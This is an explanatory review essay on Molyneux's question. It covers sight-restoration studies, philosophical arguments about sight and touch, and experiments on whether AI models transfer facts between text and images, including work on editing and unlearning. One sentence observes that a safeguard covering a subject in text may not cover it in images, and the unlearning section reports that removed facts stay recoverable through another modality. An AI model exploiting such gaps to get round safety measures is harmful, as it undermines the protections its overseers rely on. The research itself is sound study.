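Sighted people find it harder to tell which hand was tapped first when their arms are crossed. They automatically link a touch to a place in the space they see, and a touch on the right hand usually happens on the right. When their arms are crossed, this link makes them choose the wrong hand more often. Crossing the arms does not have this effect on people who have been blind from birth.

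Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, used the effect to distinguish being able to place touch in visual space from doing so automatically. They recruited 19 people born with dense cataracts, who had surgery between the ages of two months and 21 years, and 13 whose cataracts had developed in childhood. Sighted people of similar ages served as controls. Participants felt a brief vibration on each index finger, one after the other, and lifted a foot (or, in a few cases, a hand) to show which side the first one was on. One experiment used only vibrations, while in the other, three-quarters of the pairs included a sound from a loudspeaker, which gave participants a reason to think about places in the room.

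With vibrations only, crossing the hands had no detectable effect on the 12 participants born with cataracts (p = 0.48). It made the sighted controls less accurate (p < 0.001), and the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.007). When the researchers mixed in sounds, crossing the hands also impaired the judgments of the 14 participants born with cataracts, even on pairs that contained only vibrations (p < 0.001), and the effect did not differ significantly from that in sighted people. People with childhood cataracts showed the effect in both experiments.

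Badde and colleagues conclude that people need early vision to place touch in visual space automatically, but that people without it can still do so. The result fits this conclusion well, with two qualifications. Only seven of the people born with cataracts did both experiments, always starting with the vibrations-only one, so practice may have contributed to the result. Crossing the hands also seems to have affected the sighted controls somewhat more when there were sounds. The patients may therefore have a weak automatic link between touch and visual space that sounds strengthen, in which case they would differ from sighted people in degree.

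The crossed-hands effect was missing when the task used only vibrations, regardless of age at surgery. Sighted children do not show the effect in this task until about age six, so some of these patients had gained sight well before it normally appears. Developmental psychologists use the term "sleeper effect" when a lack of early experience impairs an ability that emerges only later. However, it is uncertain how early a child must gain sight to develop the crossed-hands effect, because an earlier study found a normal effect in children who had gained sight within their first five months.

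### Starting with full colour

The order of early experience may also matter within vision. According to The Hindu's *Brains that don’t see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024), the cone cells that detect colour take about four months to mature, and newborns see mostly in black and white. A child who gains sight years later skips this stage. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) notes that such children reach normal colour sensitivity within days of surgery.

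In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) tested ten Project Prakash children months or years after they gained sight. The children were much worse at recognising what was in pictures when the colour was removed, while normally sighted children of the same age did just as well without it. The researchers propose that babies first learn to recognise things by brightness and then add colour, whereas the late-sighted children had strong colour signals from the start and came to depend on them.

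The researchers tested this explanation on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Networks trained on grey pictures first and colour pictures afterwards could recognise objects in both, while networks trained on colour pictures throughout did much worse on grey ones. Delaying colour helped, whereas delaying images lowers a vision-language model's scores on visual questions. Unlike text, grey pictures still contain the edges and shapes the network has to learn.

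The simulation shows that a full-colour start is enough to produce this weakness in a network. It cannot show that the same thing caused the weakness in the children, who had also been blind for years and still saw less sharply than their peers. The result in the children is also disputed, since a later Bayesian reanalysis found no evidence that they relied on colour more than the sighted children did.

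### How firm the evidence for sensitive periods is

To establish a sensitive period, researchers have to show that an ability stays abnormal after a person has had plenty of ordinary experience. The timing study meets this standard best, because every patient had been able to see for at least ten years. Other studies suggest that early blindness also has lasting effects beyond the links between senses. In *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience*, Naveh, Attias and colleagues (2025) found that children who gained sight late were still worse at understanding social scenes and reading body language. Piller, Senna and colleagues (2023) reported another lasting effect in *Grasping behavior does not recover after sight restoration from congenital blindness*.

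People can learn some demanding visual skills years after infancy. In *Learning to perceive shape from temporal integration following late emergence from blindness*, Orlov, Raveh and colleagues (2021) moved shapes behind a slit so narrow that patients had to piece each shape together from slivers. Six of 11 patients could not do this at first, but after practice over days or months, ten could. When the shapes changed on every trial, only seven of 21 patients clearly succeeded, and six of those seven had practised on the earlier shape. Learning to see does not stop at a single age, and evidence of a sensitive period for one visual ability does not show that the others have one.

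It is much harder to say when any particular period ends. Patients who have surgery later also tend to end up with poorer eyesight, and at any given age they have had less time to use it. Researchers can adjust for these differences statistically, but with 15 or 20 patients the adjustments are unreliable. Researchers also can't always be certain that a patient was blind from birth, because doctors rely partly on parents' memories and on signs such as involuntary eye movements. A child who had some sight for the first few months, which may be the months that matter, could end up in the wrong group.

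The studies may also share patients. The Senna and Piller studies recruited through the same Ethiopian hospital and schools for the blind. One eye institute in Hyderabad supplied most of the cataract patients for both the 2019 sound-shape study and the crossed-hands study. Agreement between studies from the same place is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate groups of patients.

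## What passing or failing Molyneux's test would show

Even if surgeons could give someone perfect sight overnight, so that nobody could blame a failure on weak eyes, philosophers would still disagree about what passing or failing the test meant. Much of the modern argument goes back to the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who left a draft paper, "Molyneux's Question", when he died in 1980. It came out in 1985, and Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted it in *Vision and Mind*.

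Evans asked about a square and a circle instead of a cube and a globe, because a newly sighted person may not be able to use depth cues. He also assumed that the person really sees the two figures, and he treated how long the eyes take to recover as a separate question.

### V and B

Evans set out the dispute through two imaginary philosophers, V and B. V thinks "square" stands for one concept, which a person can apply by touch or by sight. If a newly sighted man cannot identify a square by sight, V concludes that he never fully had the concept. B, whose view is close to Berkeley's, thinks sighted adults have two concepts of a square, one for touch and one for sight, linked only by association.

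B thinks of visual experience as a flat mosaic of coloured patches. On this view, people get the concept of a seen square by noticing similarities among such mosaics, much as they get the concept of red. B cannot understand how someone who has never had a visual experience could already have that concept.

Both characters accept that blind people have real spatial concepts. Marius von Senden, who reviewed early cases of restored sight, denied that they do. He thought a blind person knows a square only as a series of sensations in time, like a tune. Evans answered by citing Pierre Villey, a blind scholar, who wrote that an hour after feeling a chair he could recall the whole of it at once, but not the order in which he had touched its parts.

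To make V's view seem natural, Evans imagined a man, deaf from birth, who has learned to call stimulations on his skin "pulsating" or "continuous". The man gains hearing and listens to two tones, one pulsating and one continuous. Evans expected almost everyone to agree that the man would know which was which. If he didn't, we would doubt that he had ever understood the words, and V thinks the same about a newly sighted man who can't recognize a square.

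The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that Evans seemed to assume that only something pulsating can represent pulsation, although the printed word "pulsating" does not pulsate. Grush, in *Skill and Spatial Content*, defends Evans with another imaginary man, Fourier, who feels a slow electrical pulse as steady warmth and hears a wailing siren as a steady note with a particular tone colour. Fourier can detect both pulsations and even tell fast from slow, but he has no reason to connect them. Ordinary people can nod in time with a siren or a flashing light. Grush argues that this shared skill lets them transfer the concept "pulsating" from one sense to another.

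Even if Evans is right about pulsation, pulsation may be a poor guide to shape. Richardson (2014), in *Space, Time and Molyneux's Question*, asks why the answer seems obvious for pulsation but not for shape. She suggests that the senses present time in the same way but space in different ways. A lemon looks some distance away, in a region of space that the viewer also sees, but it feels as if it is at the edge of the body. According to an editor's note to his paper, Evans came to doubt the comparison because an experience can itself pulsate, whereas an experience of a square is not square.

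### The argument from a shared space

Evans's case for V does not depend on the deaf man. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who perceives where something is perceives it as up, down, to the left, in front and so on. These terms are egocentric, which means that they give positions relative to the perceiver's own body.
2. Egocentric terms get their meaning from action. Someone who hears a bird on the right is ready to turn or point that way, and does not first have to work out which way it is.
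3. Touch gives a blind man this kind of information. After feeling a chair, he knows where its top is and could reach for it.
4. Sight gives the same kind of information. To see four lights in a square is to take one to be up and to the left, another to be below it, and so on.
5. There is only one space in which a person acts, which Evans calls behavioural space, so both senses give positions in the same terms.
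6. If four felt positions were enough for the man to apply the concept of a square, the same four positions should be enough when he sees them.

B would reject the fourth step. Evans replied that nothing in the man's mind is literally arranged in a square, so B has to explain what "square" describes. Evans doubted that it could describe anything other than where the lights seem to be in the world.

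Evans also proposed a simpler test. Electrically stimulating the brain's visual area makes people see flashes of light, and the researcher G. S. Brindley had used implants in two patients to produce patterns that resembled letters. In principle, an implant could make a man blind from birth see four flashes in a square, without his having to pick out an object from its background. But the flashes would have no clear distance, so he would have to take them to be equally far away before he could think of them as a square. Evans accepted this as a slight qualification to V's "yes".

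Cohen and Matthen object that V's conclusion does not follow even if both senses locate points in one space. The mind has to assemble a shape from those points, and touch and sight might do this differently. The philosopher E. J. Green, in *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch*, describes ways of coding shape that make the objection concrete. Take a square with sides of 2 cm. One sense might record four straight edges of 2 cm with a right-angled turn after each. The other might record how far the outline is from the centre, which is 1 cm at the middle of each side and

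√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 cm at each corner.

Both records describe the same square in the same space, but working that out takes some geometry. This is a serious gap in the argument, because the last step assumes that a person who has the right positions will apply the right concept. The gap is probably smallest for patterns as simple as four lights, because there are few positions to combine.

### What a pass or a failure would prove

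Green takes the dispute between V and B to be about whether sight and touch are rationally connected. They are if a fully reflective person who sees a square and feels a square could not coherently doubt that she is perceiving the same shape property through both senses. "Fully reflective" means that she reasons at least as well as people normally do, thinks the matter through, attends only to the geometry and makes no mistakes. She may still suspect that one of her senses is deceiving her. Similarly, when she looks at two squares side by side in good light, she can doubt that they are the same shape, but not that they look the same.

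A pass would not prove a rational connection. Green imagines that when a newly sighted woman first sees a square, an image of how a square feels comes to mind. She names the shape correctly, but she can still sensibly ask whether what she sees and what she imagines touching have the same property. If her brain is wired from birth to produce such images, she will pass even if B is right.

Evans sorted the possible views by the result they predict. For views on which blind people do have spatial concepts, his scheme comes to this:

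| View | Concepts of a square | Result at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| V | One, which applies by touch and by sight | Pass |
| B, with an inborn link | Two, connected by the brain's wiring | Pass |
| B, with a link found by reasoning (Leibniz) | Two, with matching structure | Pass, if told that the felt shapes are among those in view |
| B, with a learned link (Berkeley) | Two, connected by experience | Fail |

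Leibniz answered yes to Molyneux's question, but only if the man is told that the objects in front of him are the cube and the sphere. Evans calls the side that answers yes V and the side that answers no B. He put Leibniz on B's side because V thinks the man needs no such hint. The patients in the 2011 test had this kind of hint, so even a clear pass would not have distinguished V's view from Leibniz's.

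V's view also differs from the claim that people are born knowing how seen and felt shapes correspond, though the two are easy to confuse. The blind man may have learned what a square is entirely by handling squares, and a seen square may just be one more example. Similarly, people who learned the word "harmonious" from sounds might apply it to combinations of colours without further training. This would not show that they were born with a link between chords and colours. An inborn link, by contrast, needs no likeness between the shapes it connects, so evolution could in principle have connected felt squares with seen circles.

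Held and colleagues contrasted a learned mapping between touch and sight with an innate one. They left out a third possibility, that the likeness between the felt and seen shapes is obvious to anyone who perceives both. The chicks that chose correctly at first sight could have had an innate mapping or noticed an obvious likeness. These two explanations may be hard to separate by experiment, because the ability to notice a likeness could itself be inborn.

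Evans thought a failure would be more telling than a success. V predicts that anyone who has the concept and sees the shape will apply it, so one failure would undermine V's position. But the person must see the shape, and Evans dismissed most reported failures, including that of Cheselden's patient, because the patients saw only a confusion of light and colour. He was also cautious about the apparent success of S.B., a man who gained sight at 52, because researchers tested him well after his operation. Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia point out in *Molyneux's Question and the Semantics of Seeing* that "seeing" can also require background knowledge, such as how a cube looks from a particular angle. A patient might have a clear visual experience of a cube and lack only that knowledge.

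Green adds that differences between the senses could distract a patient, since sight nearly always comes with colour, and touch with hardness. A failure would be evidence against V, but not decisive evidence.

### Whether the result would apply to people who have always seen

Most philosophers who discuss Molyneux's question want to learn about ordinary perception. To draw conclusions about it from newly sighted people, they need what Green calls the Match Principle. This is the claim that the shape representations newly sighted people form by sight and by touch are intrinsically similar to those normally sighted people use to recognise shapes across the senses. Green thinks the principle is probably false, for three reasons.

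Information from sight and touch may combine only at a late stage of processing. In a 2007 experiment by Lacey and colleagues, people studied four objects made of rectangular blocks, by sight or by touch, and then had to say which of the four they were being shown or handed. Turning the object by 180 degrees made people do worse when they used the same sense both times, but made no difference when they switched senses. Green infers that recognition across the senses relies on late-stage representations that stay much the same when an object turns. Newly sighted people seem to have trouble forming these representations by sight. In one study, 11 of them could find the odd one out by colour, size or flat shape, but not by solid shape. Most people could therefore have a rational connection between sight and touch that newly sighted patients lack.

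Touch also develops differently in people who cannot see. Blindfolded sighted people recognise squares and triangles by touch more quickly in their usual orientation, whereas people blind from birth are equally quick at any orientation. Sighted people apparently learn from vision to expect shapes the usual way up, even when feeling them. A patient may therefore represent felt squares, as well as seen ones, differently from other people.

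Testing simpler features, such as edges and corners, doesn't avoid these problems. A line in an image may be the border of an object, the edge of a shadow or a scratch, and a hand can't feel a shadow. A person has to tell these apart before she can match what she sees with what she feels. Newly sighted people's trouble with shaded pictures suggests that they do this badly.

This leaves open whether sight and touch are rationally connected in normally sighted people, and neither a pass nor a failure by patients would give us much evidence either way. That also limits Evans's claim about failure. A patient who saw a square clearly, thought hard and still failed would count against V as a theory of all perceivers, but V could still be right about ordinary adults.

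Green therefore separates the question about ordinary perceivers from the question of whether sight and touch must be rationally connected in every possible perceiver. Newly sighted people could help answer the second question, because a single counterexample would show that the connection isn't necessary. Researchers would first have to check that patients see whole shapes, perhaps by showing them a square made of small curves and a circle made of short straight lines. If patients recognised these by their overall shape but still failed to match touch to sight, a natural explanation would be that they perceive the same shapes through both senses without a rational connection between the two.

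The philosopher John Campbell argues that no such perceiver could exist if the external shape alone determines what it is like to perceive it. Green replies that two senses could build up the same shape from different elements, such as its edges in one sense and distances from its centre in the other. A person might be unable to convert one description into the other by reasoning, because perception may encode shape in a form that reasoning cannot use.

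### One question or several

Some researchers would treat the shape question as only a historical thought experiment. *Perceptual reference, object files and Molyneux's Question* (Cermeño-Aínsa, 2026) discusses the doubts of Charles Spence and Nicola Di Stefano, who see no convincing evidence that sight and touch code shape amodally. The case for setting the question aside rests partly on weak results from newborns and patients, and partly on how little the two senses overlap, since nobody can feel the shape of a skyscraper. Researchers might learn more by studying when children acquire other links, such as the one between loudness and brightness. The chicks' success is a reason to keep studying the shape question for now.

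Cohen and Matthen's *Many Molyneux Questions* proposes keeping the question but dividing it by property, with properties classified by how many dimensions of space and time they involve. For example, one could ask whether a newly sighted man could tell one globe from two, or a steady light from a pulsating one. Cohen and Matthen expect the answer to be no in many cases, but think that only evidence about each property can settle it. Intuition is unreliable even on these narrower questions. Cermeño-Aínsa finds it evident that the man could tell a basketball from a golf ball, yet Cheselden's patient could not tell things apart by size. Dividing the question makes it easier to test, but V and B could have the same argument about each property.

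Cermeño-Aínsa argues that the answer to Molyneux's question is yes, and bases his case on object files. An object file is a temporary perceptual record of one object, updated as the object moves or changes. Psychologists use the idea to explain how people can track about four moving items among many, even when the items change colour or shape. He argues that these files refer to particular objects, belong to no single sense, store information in a sentence-like form and keep different kinds of feature in separate slots. On this account, a blind man who handles a sphere would store "sphere" and "round", and could retrieve them later by sight. Seeing a sphere would not have to resemble feeling one, as long as both referred to the same thing.

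The evidence for this is indirect. In a 2010 experiment, people could use sound to access information they had stored by sight, but they had presumably seen and heard things together all their lives. Cermeño-Aínsa also cites the bumblebees and the chicks, but the bees could have learned the link, and an inborn link could explain the chicks' behavior equally well. The proposal also takes the hardest step for granted. Cermeño-Aínsa holds that any sense able to decode the stored information can use it, but Molyneux's question was whether a newly sighted man's vision could decode "round".

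## Whether a model taught a new fact in one modality can use it in another

Researchers can control what an AI model learns much more closely than what a patient sees and touches. They can invent a fact, train a model on it using only pictures, and then ask about it in words. Such facts usually transfer only partly. They seem to transfer better when only the modality of the question changes than when the modality of the answer changes too, as when a model has to state something it has learned to draw.

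Nearly all of these models, unlike Molyneux's blind man, had already learned to map between modalities by training on paired data. The experiments therefore test whether a model can use that mapping to apply a new fact in another modality, as when a sighted adult reads a description of a stranger and then has to find him at a railway station.

### Why the facts must be invented

If a model trained on the sentence "flamingos are pink" then drew a pink flamingo, this would not be evidence of transfer, because the model had almost certainly seen pictures of flamingos before. An invented fact avoids this problem as long as nothing gives the answer away. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) set their facts in a fictional "MagicWorld" and checked that neither the names nor the captions hinted at the answers. They also used the possible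 answers about equally often, so that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer.

### Naming people from pictures or descriptions

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people, each with a made-up name and a fixed set of features, including age, hairstyle, clothes, facial expression and background. An image generator produced photographs of each person, and a language model wrote descriptions like those someone might give of a friend. The researchers trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open vision-language model from Google, to name the people from descriptions only, and another copy to name them from photographs only. They then tested both copies on new descriptions and new photographs of the same people.

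The copy that learned from descriptions named all 100 people from new descriptions, but only about 35 from photographs. The copy that learned from photographs named all 100 from new photographs and, over three training runs, between 62 and 68 from descriptions. The transfer gap is about 65 percentage points from text to images and about 35 from images to text. Random guessing would give 1%, so a good deal of what the copies learned carries over in both directions. But because each person kept the same clothes and background, a model could have named someone from a pink shirt and a mountain view without recognising the face.

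The model became more accurate in both modalities when each round of training showed it a new photograph or description instead of repeating a single one. Larger versions of Gemma 3, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, were also more accurate in both. Neither change improved the rate of transfer. For a given accuracy in the modality of learning, accuracy in the other stayed about the same. Even the largest of these models is small, so this is weak evidence about much bigger ones. Telling the model to recall what it had learned in the other modality made no real difference either.

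Adding paired data did help when the pairs resembled the test material. The gap narrowed when Wen and colleagues added other photographs of invented people with matching descriptions, but hardly changed when they added everyday photographs with captions. Gemma 3 could already describe ordinary pictures, so further general training in connecting pictures with words may have added little.

Training on image-caption pairs may not be enough when a concept is new to both the image encoder and the language model. In the Brown University study *Multimodal Concept Mapping*, Boppana, Yun and colleagues trained image encoders from scratch on coloured shapes, leaving out some colours, shapes and sizes. They then joined each encoder to a small language model and trained the combined model on captioned images covering all the properties, with arbitrary names for those left out earlier. The models did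 much worse on the new properties than on the old ones. The training format may explain some of this gap, because the captions for new properties always gave a full description, while the training data for the old ones also included separate questions about colour, shape and size. The encoders that missed more properties had also seen fewer images.

It is not clear why images transferred to text better than text to images in Wen's experiment. One possible reason is that a photograph shows nearly everything a description might mention, and much more. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) found the opposite pattern when it trained small open models on multiple-choice questions about real cultures. Training on text questions consistently raised scores on image questions, while training on image questions raised text scores by only about 1% to 9%. But the models may have known many of these facts already, since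 they were real, and the training may mainly have taught them how to answer that kind of question.

### Combining two facts, and removing one

Wen and colleagues also gave each person a favourite number. They trained a model to go from a description to a name, and separately from a name to a number. It did both almost perfectly, but when given a description and asked for the number, it was right only 11% of the time. A model that had learned the names from photographs gave the right number 65% of the time when given a photograph.

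This difficulty adds to the transfer gap. The model that learned names from photographs could name 64% of people from a description, and it knew the number for 99% of names. If it had combined the two steps reliably, it would have found the number from a description in about

0.64 × 0.99 ≈ 63% of cases

It scored 27%. For the model that learned from descriptions and saw a photograph, the same calculation gives about 36%, but it scored 5%. A model may therefore be able to use a fact in a second modality to answer a direct question, but not as one step in a larger task.

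A fact removed in one modality may remain in the other. Developers sometimes need a model to forget personal information, and methods for doing this without retraining the model from scratch are called machine unlearning. Wen and colleagues used a simple version, training the model to give each person a different name. When they did this in the modality in which the model had first learned the names, the old names faded about equally in both. When they used the other modality, the old names faded unevenly. For example, a model that had learned the names from photographs and was then trained on new names with descriptions lost the old names for descriptions but mostly kept them for photographs.

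More elaborate forgetting methods also leave some facts recoverable. *CAUSE* (2026) checked whether each supposedly forgotten fact could still be recovered through text, images or both, and found that many could after conventional methods were used. Its own method, which aims for consistent forgetting across text and images, left the fewest. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL and found that existing methods removed information about a person without removing the person as a whole. The remaining knowledge was not located in any one modality's part of the network, so blocking a single route to it was not enough.

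### Drawing a poster and describing it

In Wen's tests, the model always answered in words. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) looked at models that can also answer with a picture. In August 2025, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, describe the same posters in writing. They graded both against a checklist for each poster, which another AI model drafted and the researchers corrected by hand. On average, the descriptions failed 45% of the items and the drawings about 6%.

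The poster for the second Harry Potter film shows Harry holding a sword. GPT-5 drew the poster almost perfectly, but in words it described Harry as holding a wand and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on it. Aerni and colleagues call this failure "modal aphasia", after the loss of language that can follow damage to the brain.

The checklists somewhat favour the drawings. The researchers added items such as "Snape should NOT be present" because one of GPT-5's own answers had contained the mistake, and nearly all of those mistakes were in the descriptions. If these 21 items are left out, using the published counts for one round of grading, the descriptions fail just over a third of the remaining 122 items and the drawings fail 5%, so the gap is smaller but still large.

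The researchers also chose posters that GPT-5 was likely to know well, and kept the better drawing when it produced more than one. They excluded Google's and xAI's models, which could not reproduce the posters. This selection is reasonable for testing what happens when a model clearly has the visual information, but it means the 6% figure does not measure how well models draw in general. The test also covers only one system at one time, and no one seems to have repeated it on a newer leading model.

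A likely cause is that web pages often give a film's title and then show the poster, but seldom describe the poster in full. The training data would therefore have many examples that go from title to picture and few that go from title to description. Another possibility is that GPT-5 passes image requests to a separate network, which would make it less surprising that the language model cannot describe the images that network produces. OpenAI has not published the design, but Aerni and colleagues think text and image generation share a representation, because GPT-5 can edit an image accurately over several messages.

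Their controlled experiments avoid this uncertainty. They used two open unified multimodal models, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion), and trained only the language model at the centre of each, so everything new had to be stored there. In the first experiment, the models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five options for accessories. The models drew these features about three times as accurately as they stated them. On multiple-choice questions about the same people, they scored barely above the 20% or so expected from guessing.

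The second experiment used 840 abstract images, each with a shape in one corner of a patterned background. Every colour, pattern, position and shape had a made-up name. After training on 80% of the combinations, the models could also draw most of the unseen ones, so they had learned what each word stood for rather than memorising whole images. They still could not correctly answer text questions about what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner about 97% of the time, but when asked which corner a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Harmon's results are weaker evidence because it does poorly on text questions in general.

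The same gap could weaken safety measures, since a safeguard that covers a subject in text may not cover it in images.

These models did much worse than Wen's, which named 35% to 68% of people across modalities. The correct output in Wen's experiment was the same name whether the model was given a photograph or a description, whereas Aerni's models were trained to produce an image and then had to produce words. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but transfer seems to be harder when the output changes modality than when the input does.

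### Facts that appear only in training images

Li and colleagues tested this more widely in October 2026. They invented 50 facts in each of seven categories: the colour of a font, the number of objects in a collection, the shape of a badge, the arrangement of stripes on a flag, which of two countries is larger on a map, the number on a player's jersey and the title of a book. Each fact appeared in about 25 training images, and the captions never stated it. For example, a caption might be a request for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey, with the number 10 shown only in the picture. The researchers then asked in text what number was on the jersey.

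They trained three unified models: BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and GLM-Omni, an in-house model. Averaged over the seven categories, the results were as follows.

| Model | Correct when drawing | Correct when answering in text | Transfer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 22.6 |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 39.4 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 41.1 |
| Guessing in text | – | 16.0% | – |

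The jersey numbers give the clearest case. SenseNova-U1 drew the right number for 44 of the 50 players (88%) but stated the right number for none of them. A model with even a 6% chance of stating each number correctly would have got at least one right about 95% of the time. Lenient marking does not explain the result, because Li and colleagues accepted small spelling mistakes in drawn names and titles but required numbers to match exactly.

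Li and colleagues describe the text results as "direct but uneven transfer", which is generous because two of the three averages are below chance. SenseNova-U1, the best of the three models, gave 70 correct answers out of 350, where a guesser would expect about 56. A single model would score that high by luck about 2% of the time, and the best of three would do so more often. Most of the surplus comes from one category, the sizes of countries. However, the chance figure assumes a guesser who knows the possible answers, and a question such as "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" does not list them. The models may therefore know slightly more than the comparison suggests, but the evidence for direct transfer is weak.

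The evidence for transfer is stronger once the models have had some practice at linking images and text. Li and colleagues split the facts in half and added text questions with answers for one half. In a further version, they also added interleaved examples, in which the model drew a picture, described it and then answered. They tested the models on the other half, whose answers had appeared only in images.

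| Text accuracy | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 8.9% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| With text questions on other facts | 15.4% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| With interleaved examples as well | 17.1% | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| Interleaved training, drawing before answering | 20.6% | 41.1% | 34.9% |

The first row appears to cover all the facts and the other rows only the held-out half, so small changes from the first row mean little. With 25 held-out facts per category, each model answered 175 questions. Interleaved examples led to one more correct answer than text questions for SenseNova-U1 and three more for BAGEL. Only GLM-Omni improved substantially, by 25 answers, mostly on badge shapes and flag stripes.

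The results for individual categories are more convincing than the averages. After interleaved training, SenseNova-U1 correctly stated 21 of 25 badge shapes, where guessing would give five. No text had given those shapes, so the model must have learned them from the images. Training on other badges apparently taught it to describe what it had already learned to draw. This didn't work for jersey numbers or book titles, where all three models still scored zero in text.

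Letting the models draw before answering raised all three averages. On jersey numbers, where all three had scored zero out of 25, BAGEL now got one right, GLM-Omni nine and SenseNova-U1 five. Aerni and colleagues had tried something similar, telling GPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it, and its descriptions remained much worse than its drawings. But GPT-5 could not produce an image while reasoning, whereas Li's models could. Presumably they read the answer off their own drawings. If so, drawing gives them a way round the gap, and the improvement does not show that text and image generation use the same stored fact.

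Li and colleagues also report that models were more likely to state a fact if they could draw it. After interleaved training, SenseNova-U1 stated 44% of the facts it drew correctly and 8% of those it drew wrongly. This gap doesn't necessarily show shared knowledge, because the figures pool all seven categories. Shapes and sizes were easy for this model in both forms and flag stripes were hard in both, which could produce the gap even if drawing and stating a given fact were unrelated.

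*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also found knowledge that models had but could not yet use in words. It trained models on computer-generated scenes of simple objects and left some concepts out of one kind of training entirely. For example, a model could learn to draw yellow things but never meet yellow in questions or captions, or the reverse. Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. Spatial relations, sizes and counts transferred from describing images to drawing them, but only counts transferred the other way, and only slightly. However, when models were later taught the missing colours and shapes through questions, those that had already drawn them learned faster than those that had never met them.

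### Changing a fact in text

Teaching in text and testing in images gives a similar result. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three unified models on about 100 new or altered facts, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker. They taught each fact either through questions about images or through drawing. Training on one task had little effect on the other, especially for altered facts. Only about 20 facts were left for testing, so the study could easily have missed a modest transfer.

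Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, made 2,971 changes, using methods that alter a small part of a model's weights in order to replace one fact. After changing a model so that it completes a sentence about the colour of apples with "blue", for example, they had it draw an apple without mentioning the colour. The best result came from a model called BLIP3o-4B, which gave the new fact in text 76.3% of the time and in images 18.5% of the time. (The study's summary contrasts the 18.5% with a text score of about 92%, but that score comes from a different model and covers only facts about relations, such as a person's occupation.)

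Part of this shortfall has causes other than the change of modality. For facts about appearance, success fell by roughly 70% even in text when the wording differed from the sentence the researchers had edited. Some of the other facts, such as who created something, are hard to show in a picture. Getting a model to draw a blue apple is also a harder test than teaching it about an invented person, because the model must override what it has learned about red apples.

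To separate these problems, Gao and colleagues had the models write out the relevant fact before drawing. With the best editing method, the model Ovis-U1 completed the edited sentence correctly 72% of the time, mentioned the new fact in its written reasoning 54% of the time, and drew it 28% of the time. When it drew without writing first, it drew the new fact 10% of the time. Some failures therefore occurred before drawing began, while in other cases the model wrote the new fact but did not draw it.

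In all three of Gao's models, a language model turns the request into vectors, and a separate image generator uses them to make the image. The researchers measured how far an edit moved the vectors that reached the generator. Their measure was one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors, so zero means no change in direction. In Ovis-U1, the edit alone moved the vectors by 0.018. When the model first wrote the fact out, they moved by 0.154, more than eight times as far. So an edit can be strong enough to change the next word while hardly changing what the image generator receives.

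## Whether knowledge from text carries over to images, and the reverse

Invented facts are useful tests of transfer, but most of a model's knowledge comes from general training. Some of that knowledge carries over from text to images. A model that has learned from labelled photographs what crows and parrots look like can identify them as birds, even if its image training never included the word "bird". Particular facts carry over less reliably. Many models can name a landmark in a photograph but fail to recall facts about it that they learned from text. The evidence for transfer from images to text is weaker.

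### Joining two networks that learned separately

The closest machine version of Molyneux's case is a language model trained only on text, joined to an image encoder trained only on images. The language model is in the position of the blind man, and the encoder supplies the new sight. Unlike a newly sighted patient's eyes, the encoder works well from the start.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They froze both networks, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only a projector between them. An earlier system, described in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), had frozen the language model but not the encoder. Merullo and colleagues also used the simplest kind of projector, a single table of weights. Such a table could not turn the encoder's output into something the language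 model could use if the two networks organised what they had learned in completely different ways.

The researchers paired GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, with three image encoders. CLIP had learned from photographs with captions, and another encoder had learned to sort photographs into named classes. The third, BEIT, had learned only by filling in hidden parts of images, without any text. After the projector was trained on captioned photographs, GPT-J could describe new images processed by any of the three encoders. With BEIT, it did as well as with the others on general properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, but it was worse at telling a hippo from an elephant.

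Some of the detail in GPT-J's descriptions may have been guesswork. Merullo and colleagues point out that after writing "the beach", a model may mention a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text, whether or not it detected one in the image.

### Recognising birds without the word "bird"

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) used frozen networks to test knowledge of which things belong to which category. Their image encoder, DINOv2, had learned from images alone, without class labels. They joined it to versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

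The photographs showed 1,216 types of object in 53 higher categories, such as bird, vehicle and dessert. Xu and colleagues trained the projector on about 23,000 questions of the form "Is there a crow in this image?", half of which had the answer yes. In the strictest version, none of these questions mentioned a higher category. The researchers then asked the model whether new photographs contained members of these categories.

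The 8-billion-parameter model achieved a macro F1 score, which weights performance on "yes" and "no" answers equally, of 78.4 out of 100. Always giving the more common answer would score 39.2, and answering at random would score about 49. When the researchers replaced the smaller language models' trained weights with random ones, the models still learned to recognise individual types of object but scored close to chance on the broader categories. The knowledge that crows are birds must therefore have come from text.

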